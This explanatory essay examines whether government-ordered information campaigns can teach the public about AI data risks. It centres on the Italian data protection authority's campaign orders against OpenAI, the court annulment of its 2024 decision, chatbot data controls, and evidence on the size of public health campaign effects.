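# Do government-ordered information campaigns change how people understand AI data risks?

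## What a mandated campaign is, and what it would have to teach about AI and personal data

Public information campaigns are organised efforts to inform a large part of the population, usually through the mass media and for a limited time. Governments use them to warn people about tobacco or drunk driving, explain new rules and change habits. *Public information campaigns as policy instruments* (Weiss and Tschirhart, 1994) reviews 100 campaigns and describes them as communication that a government directs and sponsors to achieve a policy result, and also as government propaganda. It still concludes that governments may use campaigns, with care.

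A mandated campaign is a time-limited public information effort in mass or online media that a law, regulator or court requires, regardless of who runs it or pays for it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, to run one in 2023 and again in 2024. The 2024 campaign never ran, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) upheld the company's challenge to that order, so there is no way to measure what Italians learned from it. It is easier to establish what they would have had to learn, and until that is clear, evidence from tobacco or consumer protection is of little use for AI.

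### Campaigns, notices and lessons

A voluntary campaign can look exactly like a mandated one on television, but its sponsor is free to shrink it, stop it or leave out the awkward parts. Singapore's "Screen Smart from the Start" seems to be voluntary. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong launched it in May 2026 and called on parents to delay giving children smartphones.

A standing disclosure is a notice or label that stays with a product for as long as people can use it, such as a health warning on a packet or a privacy policy on a website. A campaign runs for a limited time and goes out to people who were not looking for the information. *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante's first order to OpenAI, treated the two separately. Its nine measures included a notice on the company's website about how it trains its models, a link to a notice in the sign-up process, and online tools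 for objecting to the use of one's data. The campaign came last, with its own deadline, and was partly meant to tell people that the notice and a tool for erasing their data existed.

Relying on people to read companies' privacy documents works badly. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 documents to find out how six American developers treat their users' chats, and six of those documents were about OpenAI alone. Consumers rarely read even one privacy policy, and reading them all would take hundreds of hours.

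Unlike a notice or a campaign, school teaching has pupils who must attend, months of lessons, and teachers who can spot and correct misunderstandings, but it doesn't reach most adults.

Mandated campaigns differ in who delivers them. Either a public body informs people because a statute requires it to, or a regulator or court orders a company to inform people about its own conduct. The second kind is called corrective advertising when its purpose is to undo false beliefs that the company helped create. The Italian orders fit this definition only loosely, since the Garante's complaint, as Euronews (2024) reported it, was that OpenAI had told people too little about what it did with their data. A company in that position has an incentive to make the message vague or turn it into publicity, which is presumably why the 2023 order required a "non-marketing" campaign with content agreed with the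 authority. A public body lacks that incentive, but it depends on the company for facts that can change from month to month.

### What people would need to know

AI data risks are the ways AI systems can expose or misuse personal data, through training, storage, human review, leaks or inference. Training means feeding a model large amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Someone who understood these risks could answer six questions about a chatbot:

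- Does its maker train models on users' chats by default?
- How can a user stop that?
- How long does the company keep the chats?
- Who may read them?
- What can leak, or be inferred?
- What did the company collect from the web?

King and colleagues concluded that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear to train on consumer chats by default. They had less evidence for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention training on chats, so they relied on a notice in the chat window. Anthropic asked for permission first until it changed its policy in the late summer of 2025. Companies usually don't train on business customers' chats by default, so an employee who learns that the chatbot at work does not train on chats may wrongly assume the same about the one at home.

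*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 53.8% did not know that their data could be used to improve a model, 35.8% knew, and 10.5% believed that it was not used. Asked whether they could opt out, which means using a setting or request to stop a company from using their data for a purpose such as training, 76.5% were unsure. The survey recorded what people said they knew, so some of the 35.8% may only have heard of the practice (recognition) and may not be able to answer factual questions about it correctly (tested knowledge).

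ChatGPT's settings in late 2026 are an example of what a campaign would have to teach. On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, chats are shared for training unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. To do so on the web, a signed-in user opens the account menu, chooses Settings, then Data controls, then "Improve the model for everyone", switches it off and selects Done. On a phone, the user starts from the profile icon in the sidebar. People who use ChatGPT without an account can also find the switch in Settings, but their choice applies only to the browser they are using.

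An advertisement could show those steps in half a minute, but the exceptions are harder to fit in. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the opt-out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. Voice mode and part of Codex, the company's coding tool, each have a separate control. In sessions under "Trusted Access", a programme for more sensitive work, OpenAI may use content to improve its models even when the switch is off.

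The steps do not carry over to other chatbots either. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning off training in Claude does not remove a person's data from models already trained or from training already under way. After a user switches off Keep Activity in Gemini, Google still uses chats to respond and to protect the service and the public, with help from human reviewers. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out at Meta in May 2025. Campaign designers would therefore have to choose between a general rule ("your chats probably train the model, so look for the setting") and exact instructions for one product, which are more useful at first but go out of date.

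People could easily confuse storage with training, which is a separate matter. ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed the link to the person's account or must hold them longer for security or legal reasons. Archiving a chat does not lead to earlier deletion, and a file that the user saved separately remains after the chat is deleted. The legal exception has mattered in practice, as when OpenAI had to explain to customers how a court order affected their data during its dispute with the New York Times. Gemini deletes activity after 18 months by default, according to Google. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, according to King and colleagues. Viewers would therefore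 be wrong about most chatbots if they assumed that the 30-day figure applied to all of them.

A limited number of OpenAI staff and contractors may read users' chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters, or improve the models. Few people are likely to picture a stranger doing this, and opting out of training removes only the last purpose. The company asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want someone to review. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from chats they received.

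Leaks are the easiest risk to illustrate. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a fault in ChatGPT in March 2023 could have shown users the names and email addresses of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, along with the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Ordinary features can also expose data. OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared by link, and stopped allowing this after a public backlash.

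Inference is harder to explain because the user never discloses the fact that the system learns. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, gives the example of a woman who never tells a chatbot that she is lonely or depressed, but the system infers it from her tone, hesitations and the subjects she keeps returning to. Advice such as "don't type in your passport number" does not prevent this kind of inference.

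A model can also repeat pieces of its training text, including personal details. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* calls this regurgitation and warns that the details may come from the web or from what users typed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that the company's models keep no copies of the text they learn from, but also that the company removes duplicates from that text to reduce the risk of repetition. Both can be true, since a model that stores no copies may still reproduce a phrase that appeared many times in its training text. A campaign message could easily overstate or understate this risk. "ChatGPT stores everything you write in its brain" is false, and "ChatGPT does not store your words" would leave most people believing that nothing they typed could resurface.

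### People who never open the app

The last question, about the web, also concerns non-users, people who have never used an AI service but whose data, taken from the web, may have trained it. Five of the six developers acknowledge that they train on public internet data. OpenAI's sources include public forums, blogs and posts, and the company says its training data may incidentally include personal information.

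Someone who wrote about an illness on a public forum ten years ago and has never tried a chatbot has no account, so she sees no sign-up notice and has no settings to change. In some jurisdictions, she can file an objection through OpenAI's privacy portal. The company asks for enough detail to find the information, such as her name, the web addresses, or examples of what the model says about her, which a non-user will not have to hand. It may also ask her to prove her identity. It then decides case by case and may weigh her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. She cannot block the company's crawler from the forum because she does not own the site.

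For people who do not use ChatGPT, mass media are close to the only channel, because they would not see better notices inside it. Many people are in a similar position. In Grosse and Ebert's initial sample of 3,270 British adults, about 64% did not use a chatbot every week in mid-2024, so they would rarely or never have seen such a notice. The Garante wrote its 2023 order for people "whether or not they are also users" of ChatGPT, and it wanted the 2024 campaign to tell non-users, too, how to oppose training on their data. Reaching non-users is the best reason for ordering a campaign when notices already exist. It is also the campaign's hardest task, because they have little reason to pay attention to an announcement about a product they do not use.

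### The argument in five premises

As a way of protecting people, a mandated campaign works only if all of the following hold:

1. People see the message.
2. They learn correct facts from it.
3. They remember those facts.
4. They act on them.
5. They are safer as a result.

Campaign researchers have long broken persuasion into steps like these. Rice and Atkin (2009), in *Public Communication Campaigns*, reproduce a list of 13 "possibly sequential" steps by the psychologist William McGuire. They run from exposure and attention, through comprehension, storing and retrieving, to deciding to act, acting, and encouraging others. The first four premises condense that list. The fifth has no counterpart in it, because McGuire's steps end with what people do and don't cover whether doing it helps.

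Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign has a reach of 60%, meaning 60% of the intended audience sees or hears it at least once. If 40% of those people learn the main fact, half of the learners still know it months later, and a fifth of those who remember change a setting, then 12% of the audience knows the fact and 2.4% has acted. A campaign can do fairly well at every stage and still change what very few people know or do, so success on one premise, such as high reach, is weak evidence for the whole argument.

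The fifth premise can fail even when the other four hold. Turning off training in ChatGPT keeps a user's future chats out of most training, but it does not affect old chats, storage, or access by staff who investigate abuse. The fourth premise is weakest for non-users, who can only make a request that the company may refuse.

A rival policy does not depend on the first four premises. Grosse and Ebert suggest that legislation could make non-use of people's data the default. Rice and Atkin, using a distinction from the communication scholar William Paisley, would call that engineering rather than education, because it changes the system without requiring individuals to change. If safety is the only concern, a regulator needs a reason to spend months teaching people to change a setting that it could order the company to change. The regulator may lack the power to give that order, or may think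 training on chats is lawful as long as people can object. In either case, a campaign is a second-best measure that can still be worth having.

### The argument from entitlement

The second justification, which does not depend on safety, is that people are entitled to know what companies do with their data. Someone who learns that her forum posts were probably used to train a model has received information she was owed, even if she decides not to object. On this view, justifying a campaign requires only the first three premises, and the campaign's result in the invented example is the 12%, not the 2.4%.

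The Garante's 2023 order fits this reading better. The campaign's stated purpose was to tell people that their data had probably been collected, that a detailed notice was available and that they could ask for erasure. The order set no target for how many should ask. A regulator whose aim is to inform people can also order a campaign and a change of default together, because changing the default would protect people without telling them anything.

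If people were entitled only to have the information publicly available, whether or not they saw it, privacy policies would already meet that duty and there would have been no reason to order a campaign. People also need to remember the information, because they usually make the choice it bears on later, for example when they are about to describe a medical problem to a chatbot.

The entitlement argument is easier to satisfy, but it does not justify a campaign that nobody noticed or that left people with the wrong idea. It also does not support a regulator's promise that the public would be safer.

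## Italy's order to OpenAI and the laws that require public information

On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. The press reported it, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 30 March its president used emergency powers to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which each member state's own authority enforces. One of the president's concerns was that OpenAI had not properly informed users, or anyone else whose data it had collected.

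On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban on condition that OpenAI take the nine measures. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had carried out seven of them, including the notices, the objection tools and an age check. The campaign was due by 15 May, and it was the only measure over which the Garante later fined OpenAI for disobeying the order.

### What OpenAI did in May 2023

OpenAI had 34 days to run a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, and it had to agree the content with the Garante beforehand. On 15 May, the last day allowed, the company reported that it had complied, although nothing had gone out on radio or television. The Garante's decision of November 2024 lists what OpenAI had done. On 15 May, the national newspaper *La Repubblica* had run an interview in its business supplement with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who talked partly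 about how people could keep their data out of training. OpenAI had bought a full page in that day's print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* for educational material about ChatGPT, and had put up a page for users on its own website. It was also working on an instructional video, which it hoped to adopt jointly with the Garante and release through the authority's channels.

Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition". It said OpenAI had not told it about the campaign in advance or agreed the terms with it, and it asked for a new plan that could reach the people whose data the company had probably processed. OpenAI replied on 23 May, offering to place messages on national television and radio. These would explain how it trained ChatGPT, make clear that training involved personal data, and tell people where to find more information and how to use their rights.

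The authority turned this down as well. On 22 June it wrote that it could not judge the campaign's impact, especially that of the planned social media activity, because OpenAI had given it no information on which to base a judgment. It found that the newspaper and television plans fell short of its expectations and were unlikely to reach the audience it wanted. It also refused to let OpenAI use the authority's logo.

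The order specified the media and the message but set no budget, minimum length or minimum reach, so OpenAI had to guess how much was enough and the Garante had to judge by impression. The Garante could easily have required a minimum reach, and compliance would have been fairly easy to check because broadcasters and publishers already measure their audiences.

In its final reasons, the Garante held that OpenAI had not agreed on the campaign with it, and that the campaign's choice of media, message format and very short duration made it unsuitable for reaching the general public. It was most concerned about non-users, who received no other information. Usage figures support this concern. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, roughly 3% of a population of about 59 million, but its training data could include information about anyone who appeared on the public web. A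 page on OpenAI's website could hardly reach the other 97%, and readers of a business supplement were more likely than most Italians to have heard of ChatGPT already.

### The decision of November 2024

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. OpenAI argued, among other things, that it had informed the public since 2016 through some 170 posts, research papers and notices, all searchable through an index. Standing disclosures like these help only people who already know there is something to look for.

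OpenAI also said it had received no complaints and no requests from people exercising their rights between November 2022 and March 2023, and it presumed that users had suffered no harm. This is weak evidence about non-users, because people rarely complain about a company that they don't know has their data. According to the Garante, the privacy policy in force in March 2023 existed only in English and covered only users' data. OpenAI confirmed that non-users at first had no way to opt out.

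On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The total included €9 million for linked failures over the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, €320,000 for not notifying the authority of the March 2023 leak, and €5.68 million, nearly eighteen times as much, for disobeying the campaign order. The Garante considered the leak minor because it potentially affected only 440 people in Italy and OpenAI had fixed it quickly. It considered the disobedience serious because ChatGPT's return to Italy had depended on the order.

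The decision also imposed a second campaign, as an additional penalty under Article 166(7) of Italy's Privacy Code. This provision lets the Garante order an offender to run an "institutional communication campaign" about data protection. The Garante had never used it before, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The new order was much more specific than the old one about time:

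| | Order of 11 April 2023 | Decision of 2 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Radio, television, newspapers, internet | The same |
| Length | Not specified | Six months |
| Deadlines | 15 May 2023 | Plan within 60 days of notification of the decision; start within 45 days of notification that the Garante had approved the plan |
| Content | Probable collection of data for training; the notice; the erasure tool | How ChatGPT works; what it means for data protection; collection of users' and non-users' data for training; people's rights, especially to object and to have data erased |
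| Control | Content agreed with the Garante | Content approved in advance by the Garante |
| Report afterwards | None in the campaign clause | Within 60 days of the end |

The campaign's aim also grew, from informing people of a few facts in 2023 to promoting public understanding and awareness in 2024. But in its final report, OpenAI had to send only information useful for judging whether it had complied, including how it had honoured, or would honour, requests from people who objected or wanted their data erased. The order did not require surveys before or after the campaign or set a target for how many people should know what, so OpenAI could have complied in full without anyone finding out whether viewers had understood the message.

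"Any useful information" is a broad phrase, so the Garante could perhaps have asked for a survey when it approved the plan. But the order did not require one from either side, although the authority had complained in June 2023 that it had no way to assess the first campaign's impact. The number of objections and erasure requests would have been a poor substitute, because it would have missed everyone who understood the message and did not mind, and included people who objected because they had misunderstood.

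People could also learn only a limited amount from this kind of penalty. The Garante could make OpenAI talk about ChatGPT, but other developers train on public web data too. An Italian who saw six months of messages about OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that only OpenAI trained on such data.

### Suspension and annulment

On 21 March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma declared that OpenAI's appeal had automatically suspended the campaign, which had not yet begun. It suspended the fine only on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. A company can therefore halt an Italian campaign order of this kind by appealing, without putting up money or persuading a judge that the order is doubtful. That is a serious weakness in a measure meant to inform people about products that change every few months. In this case almost a year passed between the suspension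 and the judgment.

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. The judge, Damiana Colla, needed only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, which concerned whether the Garante had the power to decide the case.

Under the GDPR, a company that handles the data of people in several member states answers mainly to one "lead authority", the one in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. This arrangement is called the "one-stop shop". OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment. The Garante had opened its proceedings twenty days earlier and decided the case more than eight months after the recognition.

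The Garante argued that it kept the power to punish breaches that had ended by February 2024. It sent the question of ChatGPT's false statements about people to Ireland because it regarded that breach as continuing, and kept the others. It treated the failure to run the campaign as an offence completed on a single day, 15 May 2023. One could object that this breach also continued, since Italians were just as uninformed the next day, but the court did not reach that question.

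Judge Colla rejected the Garante's sorting of breaches by type. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has taken a final decision. The Garante read the opinion as covering only continuing breaches, because the Board had written that the problem "mainly" concerned those. The judge took "mainly" to mean only that such cases were more common. She added that if competence depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could act. Other national authorities that had opened cases on the same conduct had passed their files to Ireland.

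The court therefore did not rule on OpenAI's legal arguments against the mandated campaigns. OpenAI had disputed the Garante's use of its general power to enforce GDPR compliance as the basis for the 2023 campaign order, and had invoked the principle that penalties must be lawful and clearly defined. It had also argued that the second campaign was disproportionate. The court annulled only the 2024 decision, so the 2023 order still formally stands, but the penalty for disobeying it no longer applies.

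Lawyers disagree about whether any authority can still pursue OpenAI's alleged breaches. In its commentary *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes that the Irish authority will now deal with all of them, including the failure to carry out the earlier order. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power depends on the company having an establishment in its country, which OpenAI did not yet have at launch. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek got one recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would fall, and possibly no authority could punish its earlier conduct.

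Their doubt seems especially strong for the campaign, because Ireland would have to punish a company for disobeying the Italian authority's order. For the public, the old breach matters less than whether some authority could order a new campaign. The Irish authority has the same general power that the Garante relied on in 2023. But it would have to use that power from Dublin to place messages in Italian newspapers and on Italian television, and OpenAI could raise the objections that the Rome court left open.

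There is little sign that this will happen. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns a single complaint about OpenAI Ireland, which was lodged with the Dutch authority and ended in a settlement. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) published a report on its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. The Commission does not seem to have announced an inquiry into how OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

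The Data Protection Commission's recent work has been aimed at the companies themselves. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, it reported that several unnamed companies had planned to train models on data from private messages and had now committed not to. That protects people who have never heard of the issue, including those who merely wrote to someone whose inbox is connected to an AI agent.

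PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court. Nobody seems to have reported an appeal. The Garante has taken the 2024 decision off its website and describes the removal as temporary, but this doesn't show whether it has appealed.

### Whether the orders were proportionate

OpenAI has a reasonable case that it was short of time and resources. It had little more than a month to comply. At the start of 2023 it had fewer than 400 employees, with no marketing department and no communications office in Europe, and many data protection authorities were sending it questions at once. OpenAI said that at worst it had misread the order, and that it had worked hard to do better after the Garante's letter of 18 May. At the hearing in April 2024 it called the episode a misunderstanding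 and offered to run a new campaign with the authority.

The Garante replied that companies must have the structures and resources their activities require, and that lacking them does not excuse a breach. It could also have pointed out that the deadline does not explain the lack of agreement, since sending a draft to the authority takes an afternoon. OpenAI argued that it could go ahead without an agreed text because the order had already spelled out the main points. The order did specify the facts but not the wording, which is where a company with a product to promote has most room to soften the message.

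The €5.68 million penalty was about 0.6% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million. The legal maximum for disobeying an order is 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, so the Garante could have fined OpenAI up to about €38 million. The commentator writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum thought the underlying breaches were hard to contest but questioned the total fine of €15 million when the Garante announced it. It was close to the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company that critics accused of mass biometric surveillance. That comparison is a fair point about the fine as a whole, but it doesn't help much in judging the part for the campaign, which depends on how much a regulator should fine a company for ignoring a condition it set for letting a service back into the country.

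The six-month campaign is harder to defend in the form the Garante ordered. In its tenth ground of appeal, OpenAI argued that this penalty was inadequately reasoned, disproportionate and unreasonable. The Garante had cited the gravity of the breaches, the very large number of people affected, the novelty of the technology and the failure of the first campaign. These are good reasons for ordering some campaign, but they don't explain why it should last six months rather than two, or why it had to use all the main media.

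A proportionality test usually asks whether a lighter measure would have achieved the same aim. Emailing users probably would have been enough to inform them, since OpenAI had their addresses and had written directly to everyone potentially affected by the March 2023 leak. Only non-users had to be reached by radio and television. An order that set a target for how many non-users the campaign should reach, and that ended once the campaign met it, would have been easier to justify and might have been cheaper for the company.

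Within weeks of the 2023 ban, OpenAI had published a notice about training and given people a way to object. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary lists these among the real achievements of the Italian intervention. They arguably made a campaign useful rather than unnecessary, since it could tell non-users about the objection tool.

### Duties that do not depend on an offence

The Garante could order a campaign only because it had found a company at fault. Other laws require public bodies or firms to inform people even when no one has broken a rule.

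The broadest requirement is Article 57(1)(b) of the GDPR. Since May 2018, it has made every national data protection authority responsible for promoting public awareness and understanding of the risks, rules, safeguards and rights connected with the processing of personal data, with specific attention to activities for children. The Garante described the purpose of its failed 2023 campaign in almost the same words, so it had in effect asked OpenAI to carry out and pay for part of the Garante's own duty.

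A campaign under Article 57 could cover all AI developers, and no company could suspend it by appealing. The authority would have to pay for it from its own budget, though, and each authority chooses the method and the amount. A press release can count. The Irish statement of December 2026 reminded people that they can opt out of AI training and encouraged them to study companies' policies and opt-out mechanisms, documents that consumers rarely read. Authorities must publish an annual report on their activities, but the GDPR does not require them to test whether those activities improve public understanding. Surveys measure how many people have heard of the GDPR, but no requirement in Article 57 depends on the results.

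Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers AI literacy. Its original version, which has applied since February 2025, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures so that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, know enough about AI. It does not require companies to measure what those people know. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the companies' duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage such measures. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council reached a political deal in May 2026 on changing the act, mainly with industrial AI systems in view. The choice between the two versions of Article 4 makes little difference to public campaigns, because both concern people who work with AI on a company's behalf and neither covers, for example, a person whose old forum posts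 trained a model. Article 66 comes closest to a public duty. It gives the European AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, the task of supporting the Commission in promoting public awareness of AI's benefits and risks, but it does not oblige anyone to run a campaign.

The United Kingdom's law goes furthest in requiring evaluation. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has had a duty to promote media literacy since the Communications Act 2003. The Online Safety Act 2023 added a more specific duty to raise public awareness of how people can protect themselves online, including how to protect their personal information. Ofcom must publish a strategy for this work and assess its progress towards the strategy's objectives in an annual statement. It must also recommend ways for others, including online companies, to evaluate their own media literacy activities. The law does not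 prescribe how Ofcom must assess its own progress, so it could do so without testing anyone's knowledge. The newer duty covers search services and services where users share content with each other, so it applies only partly to AI chatbots.

In 2024 Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced a bill directing the US Department of Commerce to run a national campaign on the benefits and risks of AI and on how common it is in daily life. It lapsed with that Congress. They reintroduced it in 2025, and it will lapse again in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. The closest American precedent with legal force is the corrective advertising order.

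## How large the effects of public information campaigns are in other fields

Public health researchers have evaluated campaigns for decades, on subjects such as seat belts and sunburn, and their results are the best guide to what a campaign about AI data could achieve. Successful campaigns typically change the behavior of a few people in every hundred. A gain that small is easy to confuse with a change that was already under way, so the reliability of each estimate depends heavily on how researchers measured it.

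### Separating a campaign from everything else

Suppose a regulator runs advertisements for six months, and the share of adults who know that companies may train chatbots on users' chats rises from 36% to 50%. Some of those people would have learned it anyway, from the news or a colleague. The background trend is the change that would have happened without the campaign. To estimate it, evaluators need a comparison group of similar people the campaign did not reach, such as residents of another region. If knowledge there rose from 36% to 44% over the same six months, the background trend was 8 percentage points and the campaign added 6.

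Many evaluations have no comparison group. *Pre- and Post-Evaluation of the Reach and Impact of a Nationwide Media Campaign* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed Ethiopians with good knowledge rose from 86% before a national nutrition campaign to 88% after it. The campaign, the background trend or chance could each explain the two-point rise. A review of mental health campaigns on social media, *The Effectiveness of Social Media Campaigns in Improving Knowledge and Attitudes* (2025), found that attitudes generally improved after campaigns, but noted that stigma had been falling in many rich countries for 30 years.

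A comparison group can also hide a real effect. In the 1970s and 1980s, several towns ran programmes to prevent heart disease, and their residents' health risks fell by about as much as in towns without one. *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour* (Wakefield, Loken and Hornik, 2010), a review in *The Lancet*, says national campaigns on blood pressure and cholesterol probably contributed to the improvement everywhere, which would mean the comparison towns had received a campaign too. Similarly, *U.S. health campaign effectiveness* (Snyder and Hamilton, 2000) found that campaigns had smaller measured effects where the behaviour was already improving in the control communities.

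A national television campaign reaches every region, leaving none for comparison, so evaluators often compare people who remember the advertisement with people who don't. This leads to recall bias, because the two groups differ in other ways. Someone who already worries about privacy is more likely to notice an advertisement about it, remember it and change a setting, even if the advertisement didn't influence her. The review of mental health campaigns found that people who were aware of a campaign were much more likely to seek help, but people who are thinking of seeking help probably also pay more attention to such campaigns.

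Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same people over time, or by measuring how much advertising was broadcast where they live. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking Disparities* followed American school-leavers into adulthood and found no link between their exposure to anti-tobacco campaigns and whether they later took up smoking. Most earlier studies had questioned people only once, and most of those had linked exposure to less smoking. *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) used monthly advertising records from 210 American media markets instead of teenagers' memories. Teenagers' interest in drugs may affect what they remember, but not how many advertisements the government buys in their city.

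### What the averages show

The most cited benchmark is *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns on Behavior* (Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues, 2004), which averages results from 48 American health campaigns with 168,362 respondents. It expresses each result as an effect size r, a correlation between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly exposure to a campaign is associated with the outcome.

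An r can be converted into percentage points. Doubling a small r gives the change in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. Multiplying that by the standard deviation of the behaviour gives the change in points. If a share p of people already do something, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half of them do it and 0.3 when a tenth do. An r of .05 therefore means a change of about 5 points (0.10 × 0.5) when half already do it and about 3 points (0.10 × 0.3) when a tenth do.

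| Behaviour | r | Gain in points if about half already do it | Gain in points if about a tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing seat belts | .15 | 15 | 9 |
| Oral health | .13 | 13 | 8 |
| Drinking less alcohol | .09 | 9 | 5 |
| Preventing heart disease | .05 | 5 | 3 |
| Smoking | .05 | 5 | 3 |
| Breast and cervical cancer screening | .04 | 4 | 2 |
| Sexual behaviour | .04 | 4 | 2 |

An effect of r = .05 is small, but in an audience of ten million, a gain of 3 percentage points is 300,000 people. Campaigns usually change knowledge more than behaviour, with an average r of about .10 for knowledge.

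These averages are probably somewhat too high. Snyder and colleagues included only campaigns with results in academic journals or scholarly books, and researchers are less likely to publish findings from a campaign that had no effect. The results are also short-term.

Seat belt campaigns have the largest effect in the table, partly because the police can fine people who don't wear them. Snyder and colleagues found larger effects when a campaign came with enforcement, and Snyder and Hamilton cite announcements of random roadblock checks as an example. North Carolina's "Click It or Ticket" programme combined advertising with police checks, and seat belt use rose from 63% to 80%. Under Washington state's version, use rose from 83% to 95%. The advertisements in such programmes mainly tell people about a new risk of being fined, and much of the gain may come from that risk.

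Helmus, Hiatt and Becerra-Ornelas (2022), in *Do National Security Communication Campaigns Work?*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examined 41 reviews of public health campaigns for lessons the American military could use. The effects were consistently small, and the reviewers had judged about three-quarters of the individual studies effective. The report advises planners to assume small effects, to use other policy tools alongside the campaign, and to test the results properly, because casual observation will not detect effects this small.

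More recent reviews have not produced firmer numbers. *Assessment of global antimicrobial resistance campaigns conducted to improve public awareness* (2024) found reports of significant improvements after both large and small campaigns about antibiotics, but many of the studies were observational, so it was hard to tell whether the campaigns caused the improvements.

### Handing people the means to act

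Robinson, Tansil and colleagues (2014), in *Mass Media Health Communication Campaigns Combined with Health-Related Product Distribution*, reviewed 22 studies of campaigns that combined messages with free or discounted products such as condoms, bicycle helmets, child car seats and nicotine patches. In the 17 studies that allowed the calculation, the median gain in the promoted behaviour was 8.4 percentage points, and the middle half of results ran from 2.7 to 14.5. Studies with the strongest designs had a median of 7.7, so weak methods don't seem to explain the result.

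Robinson and colleagues concluded that adding a product makes a campaign considerably more effective. They found a median relative increase of 77.8%, against about 10% for the campaigns without products in the meta-analysis by Snyder and colleagues. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of adding a product. Only about 10% of people were using the products beforehand, so even a small gain in percentage points is a large relative increase. At that starting level, the average r of .09 in Snyder and Hamilton's analysis would mean a gain of about 5 percentage points, a relative increase of more than half. A fairer comparison might be a gain of 8 percentage points with a product against 5 without.

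The more direct comparisons also favour campaigns that offer a product, but they rest on few studies. Condom use rose by a median of 4.0 points in four studies of campaigns that distributed condoms and 1.5 points in four studies of campaigns that did not, though it fell in some campaigns of both kinds. In one study of smokers, calls to a telephone helpline rose by about 50% after a message alone and by about 100% when the message came with an offer of a free cigarette substitute.

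### Which behaviours move, and for how long

Wakefield and colleagues concluded that campaigns are much more likely to succeed when people have to do something once or occasionally, such as getting vaccinated, than when they have to change a habit, such as what they eat. In one of their examples, American news media covered the debate over whether aspirin was linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness. Parents abruptly stopped giving aspirin to their children, and cases fell. Warnings on the bottles later brought a smaller further drop. Parents had only one product to avoid and could do so easily. Diet and physical activity are much harder to change because the advice is complicated and people have to make the choice again every day amid constant commercial advertising.

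The effects of campaigns also depended on access to services. Cervical screening campaigns increased attendance in the short term when screening was easy to get and women received reminder letters. Without an organised screening service, they produced little or no detectable increase.

Wakefield and colleagues report that the effects of campaigns on smoking, diet, exercise and organ donation usually fade when the advertising stops. *Evaluation of the population-level impacts of the LiveLighter® obesity prevention campaign* (2024) cites tobacco research suggesting that changing behaviour takes at least 100 rating points a week, equivalent to every member of the target audience seeing one advertisement a week. The Australian campaign bought between 119 and 264 points a week and reached 66% to 88% of its audience at least once.

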